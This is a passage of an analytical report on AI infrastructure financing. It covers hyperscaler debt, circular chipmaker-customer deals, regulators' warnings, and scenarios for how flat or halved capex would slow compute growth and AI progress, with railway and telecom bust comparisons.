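The rows overlap, so adding them up would count the same money several times. The Federal Reserve's $680 billion doesn't include all of the $599 billion that a market estimate gives for AI debt issued in 2026, because the Federal Reserve excludes some private sales, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains. The trillions are mostly commitments to buy or rent things later, and much of that money will be counted again as ordinary capex.

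The four largest hyperscalers could just about pay for this year's capex without borrowing, since Morgan Stanley's forecast of their operating cash flow roughly matches their capex guidance. That would leave nothing for dividends, share buybacks or repaying old debt. Next year they will need outside money. Brill expects hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If lenders refused to cover that gap, hyperscalers planning to spend a combined $1 trillion would have to cut back to about $800 billion, close to the 2026 level. Losing access to the bond market would therefore probably hold hyperscaler spending flat rather than halve it, as long as the companies' older businesses stayed profitable.

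Weaker borrowers have much less protection. By late July, S&P Global had cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Many funds have rules against holding junk bonds, so another downgrade could suddenly reduce the number of willing lenders. OpenAI is even more vulnerable because its revenue doesn't cover its compute bill.

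### Suppliers that fund their customers

Chipmakers also help finance purchases of their own chips. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve's account of this practice. A small AI company borrows money to buy chips and offers them as collateral. The chipmaker guarantees the chips' future value, which makes the lender more willing to lend. Often, the chipmaker also buys shares in the borrower.

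In November 2025 Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic announced a deal in which the money can go round in a circle.

1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
3. Microsoft has to buy Nvidia chips to supply that computing, so some of Nvidia's money can come back to it as sales.
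4. Microsoft earns rent from Anthropic over several years, and Anthropic uses the chips to build and sell models.

Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft has since grown to $44.9 billion, due by May 2033. That is $6.4 billion a year over about seven years, enough to rent 0.28 gigawatts at Morgan Stanley's figure of $23 billion per gigawatt. The servers for that capacity would cost about $7 billion. So if Nvidia invests the full $10 billion, it will probably put in more than it gets back from first-time chip sales under this contract. Nvidia also gets shares in Anthropic, so the deal looks like a real investment rather than a way to invent revenue.

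These arrangements risk causing several losses at once. If Anthropic's revenue stalled, Nvidia's shares in the company would fall just as orders for new chips dried up, and Microsoft would own chips whose intended customer couldn't pay. A chipmaker that guarantees the resale value of its chips runs the same risk, because it has to pay out when old chips are cheap, which is also when few people want new ones. Anthropic now depends much less on its suppliers' money, because it raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, more than five times what Nvidia and Microsoft promised.

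### The warnings and the reply

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is now more likely to spread to another. A year earlier, the Bank had cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The new report also says that AI investment has supported global growth, spillovers between markets have been limited, and the British financial system has been resilient. It warns about what a fall in expected AI revenue could do to lenders, but does not predict that revenue will fall.

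American officials have similar worries. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of 23 market contacts, 87% named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said hidden obligations can worsen a sell-off because investors can't tell who will bear the losses.

The rating agencies are concerned about the borrowers themselves. Moody's said that capex plans could "threaten credit quality" at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which it considers very strong today, and at Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. S&P expects six companies, including SpaceX, to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026).

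Brill is less worried about hyperscalers' debt. It has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion, so a little over one year of the extra earnings would repay the extra debt. This comparison makes the companies' finances look better than they are, because it leaves out depreciation, and the companies have to spend part of those earnings on replacing chips that wear out.

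The companies reply that they can't build fast enough to meet demand. Microsoft said so again in October when it postponed some of its spending, and chip rents rose about 30% early in the year, which supports the claim. This is good evidence of demand for today's chips but weaker evidence of demand for data centres that will open in 2028, particularly since AI developers pay part of their rent with investors' money.

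Higher interest rates alone would do little to slow construction. If a company borrowed half the $38.9 billion cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity, an extra percentage point of interest would add about $0.19 billion a year, compared with Morgan Stanley's estimate of $12.1 billion in profit from renting out the chips. Stricter loan terms could matter more. Brill says lenders increasingly want faster repayment and prefer finished data centres to unfinished ones, but builders need most of the money before construction ends.

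### Slower growth without a crash

Morgan Stanley expects capex to keep rising through 2028, but much more slowly. The table gives its forecasts for the four largest hyperscalers' data centre spending, which cover more than the companies' own capex guidance does. The last column converts the forecasts into compute. It starts with 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 13.3 million of them added that year, and assumes that the same money buys 30% more compute each year.

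| Year | Data centre capex | Change | Growth in the stock of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $917 billion | +97% | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | $1.47 trillion | +60% | 2.3-fold |
| 2028 | $1.64 trillion | +12% | 1.8-fold |

Morgan Stanley's separate forecast of power capacity gives nearly the same answer. The bank expects the four companies' capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2025 to 144 in 2028, or about 1.6-fold a year. If computing power per watt keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, their compute would grow 2.2-fold a year on average.

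The bank expects the slowdown in 2028 because chips, land, electricity and workers are scarce, and because the companies will have built ahead for the demand they expect from 2027 to 2029. S&P also assumes in its models that capex growth slows in 2028, and so does Brill. Their agreement is weak evidence, because none of them has seen the companies' 2028 budgets. UBS, a Swiss bank, complained in July of "limited visibility" on capex beyond 2027. Analysts may also be too cautious, as the companies themselves were in January, when their guidance for 2026 was roughly $90 billion lower than it is now.

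Frontier developers also face a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's budget, because their compute can't outgrow the world's indefinitely. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so within about five years they can no longer outgrow the industry. If Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI grew as quickly, the five developers would reach the limit sooner. Together they had between 38% and 50% of running compute at the end of 2025, so at the same rates they would reach 80% between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They may never reach that share, since Google and Meta need many of their chips for search and advertising.

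Once developers have to grow at the industry's pace, a drop from fourfold to threefold annual growth would cut their compute growth rate by about a fifth. If the industry was growing only 1.8-fold by then, as in the table, the rate would fall by more than half, even with capex at a record high. To keep compute growing fourfold, the industry would have to roughly triple its spending every year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up the whole economy, but it sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly.

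### If spending stays flat or halves

To see what a real downturn would do, suppose that the world's stock of compute has just tripled, that chips keep improving by 30% a year for the same money, and that nobody retires any. Call the current stock 1. Two-thirds of it arrived in the past year, so with flat spending:

year 1: 1 + 0.67 × 1.3 = 1.87

year 2: 1.87 + 0.67 × 1.3² = 2.99, or 1.60 times the year before

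year 3: 2.99 + 0.67 × 1.3³ = 4.46, or 1.49 times the year before

If spending halves and stays there, half as much compute is added. The proportional rule, under which capability growth slows by the same percentage as compute growth, then gives the new pace of progress. The last two columns show how long time horizons would take to double. The first of these applies the rule to all of the current pace, and the second assumes that compute drives only the old trend of doubling every seven months, which is about half the current pace.

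| Spending | Growth in compute | Growth rate compared with tripling | Doubling time, compute drives everything | Doubling time, compute drives half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps tripling | 3.00-fold | 100% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Flat, year 1 | 1.87-fold | 57% | 6.3 months | 4.7 months |
| Flat, year 2 | 1.60-fold | 43% | 8.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Flat, year 3 | 1.49-fold | 36% | 9.9 months | 5.4 months |
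| Halved, year 1 | 1.43-fold | 33% | 11.0 months | 5.6 months |
| Halved, year 2 | 1.39-fold | 30% | 11.9 months | 5.7 months |
| Halved, year 3 | 1.37-fold | 28% | 12.7 months | 5.8 months |

Freezing the budget cuts the growth rate by 43% in the first year, and halving the budget instead cuts it by only another 24 percentage points. If compute drives only half of progress, time horizons still double faster after three years of halved spending than they did before 2024.

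The forecast depends more on how much of AI progress compute drives than on how much spending slows. After three years of flat spending, today's 27-hour time horizon would grow to nearly four months of work if compute drives all progress, and to almost two years if it drives half. With spending halved, it would grow to a little over one month in the first case and about 13 months in the second.

The forecast depends slightly on the starting growth rate. Recent growth has been closer to 2.5-fold than threefold, and from that rate, flat spending would give 1.78-fold growth in the first year. Retiring old chips would also reduce growth more than it does now. After three years of halved spending, chips at least four years old would make up 12% of the stock, and scrapping them would cancel a good part of a year's growth.

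#### If AI researchers can replace chips

The result depends heavily on how easily AI research labour can replace compute. After three years of flat spending, a typical developer would have about a sixth of the compute it would have had on trend. Suppose it also has ten times the research labour it would have had without AI. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, its research input, which combines labour and compute, would be about 0.3 times what ordinary labour and on-trend compute would provide, and algorithmic progress would slow badly despite the extra labour. If the elasticity is 2, its research input would be about 3.2 times that baseline, and the developer would barely need the missing chips for research, though its training runs would still be smaller. The AI researchers also have to run on the same chips, so ten times the labour would be harder to supply in a slump.

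#### Who would get the chips

A spending slowdown might affect frontier developers more or less than the rest of the industry. If other customers cut back, chip rents would fall, and a developer with plenty of cash could rent the spare chips. If frontier developers doubled their share of the world's compute over three years, their compute would grow by an extra third of a doubling each year. In the first year of halved spending, it would then grow almost as fast as the industry's would under flat spending. But a developer that relied on new investment to pay its rent might lose chips it already used.

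#### How fast a cut could happen

A sudden halving of spending looks unlikely, partly because of the same contracts that worry the Bank of England. Alphabet's purchase commitments alone could keep its spending near the 2026 level until about 2030. Suppliers would probably renegotiate in a severe crisis, because a smaller order is worth more to them than a claim on a bankrupt customer, but renegotiating takes time. Chips already on order would keep arriving, and models trained on them would come out some months later, so AI progress might look normal for most of the first year of a downturn.

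### What railways and telecoms left behind

In Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, share prices peaked in 1845, but spending on construction kept rising until 1847 because companies had lines to finish. Many shareholders lost more than half their money. The railway network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, and trains ran on those lines for generations.

The Federal Reserve compares the present boom with the broadband boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and 樊 reports that AI investment may soon be growing faster than telecom investment did then. Suppliers also funded their customers in that boom. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which sold broadband to offices and bought much of its equipment from Lucent. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, and another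 company bought most of its remaining assets for about $42.5 million. Today's hyperscalers have far more cash than Winstar had, but some of the smaller companies that rent out AI chips look more like Winstar.

Fibre-optic cable laid before the telecom bust remained useful afterwards. Carriers were using only a small part of it, and the rest lay unused until internet traffic grew enough to need it. Old fibre even became more useful over time, because engineers could send more data through the same glass by putting better equipment at each end. Chips can't be upgraded this way. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, the same computing power costs 27% of its original price after five years and 7% after ten, so a data centre full of chips that sat unused for ten years would be worth little more than its building and grid connection.

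Data center buildings are long-lived. They take roughly a third of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, and a later owner could fill them with new chips much sooner than it could build from scratch. The chips would also stay in use through a short slump, because a lender that seized a two-year-old chip would earn more by renting it out than by switching it off. So a two-year bust might mainly change who owned the compute and how much they charged for it. A six-year bust would leave AI developers with old chips and too few new ones, a problem that the people who inherited railways did not have.

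### Which figures would move first

The lead times in the table below combine the construction and installation delays described earlier with an assumed six months to train and release a model. They are rough, but they put the figures in a sensible order.

| Published figure | Sign of a slowdown | How far ahead of capability | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates and terms on loans to weaker AI borrowers | Lenders demand much more or refuse to fund construction | 1.5 to 2.5 years | Rates have risen relative to safe bonds |
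| Purchase commitments and unstarted leases | The totals stop growing | 1 to 4 years | Alphabet's commitments rose by $217 billion in three months |
| Hyperscalers' capex guidance | Cuts at several companies at once | About 1 year for servers, up to 2.5 for buildings | Higher than in January at all four |
| AI chip sales, in H100-equivalents | Quarterly additions level off | 9 to 12 months | Growing about 2.5-fold a year |
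| Frontier developers' spending on compute | Growth falls well below threefold a year | About 6 months | Growing three- to fourfold a year |
| Time horizons | Doubling takes longer than 3.6 months | None | No slowdown so far |

The Bank of England found that lower-rated AI borrowers now pay more relative to safer ones, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Strong companies don't yet face the same pressure. Brill notes that investment-grade bonds in general still pay a premium of less than 0.8 percentage points over government bonds. TSMC's spending on equipment would be the earliest sign of a change in chip supply, since it takes about two years to result in extra chips.

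Share prices move earliest but give too many false alarms. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November 2026, then recovered part of it. No large hyperscaler could have changed its construction plans in that time. Guidance can also mislead, because a cut like Microsoft's in October may only reflect late deliveries.

Falling chip rental prices are the hardest sign to interpret, because they could mean that customers are leaving or that a new generation of chips has made computing cheaper. Forecasters could distinguish between the two by checking how many chips are in use. Rising capital spending can also hide a slowdown if higher memory prices absorb much of the extra money.
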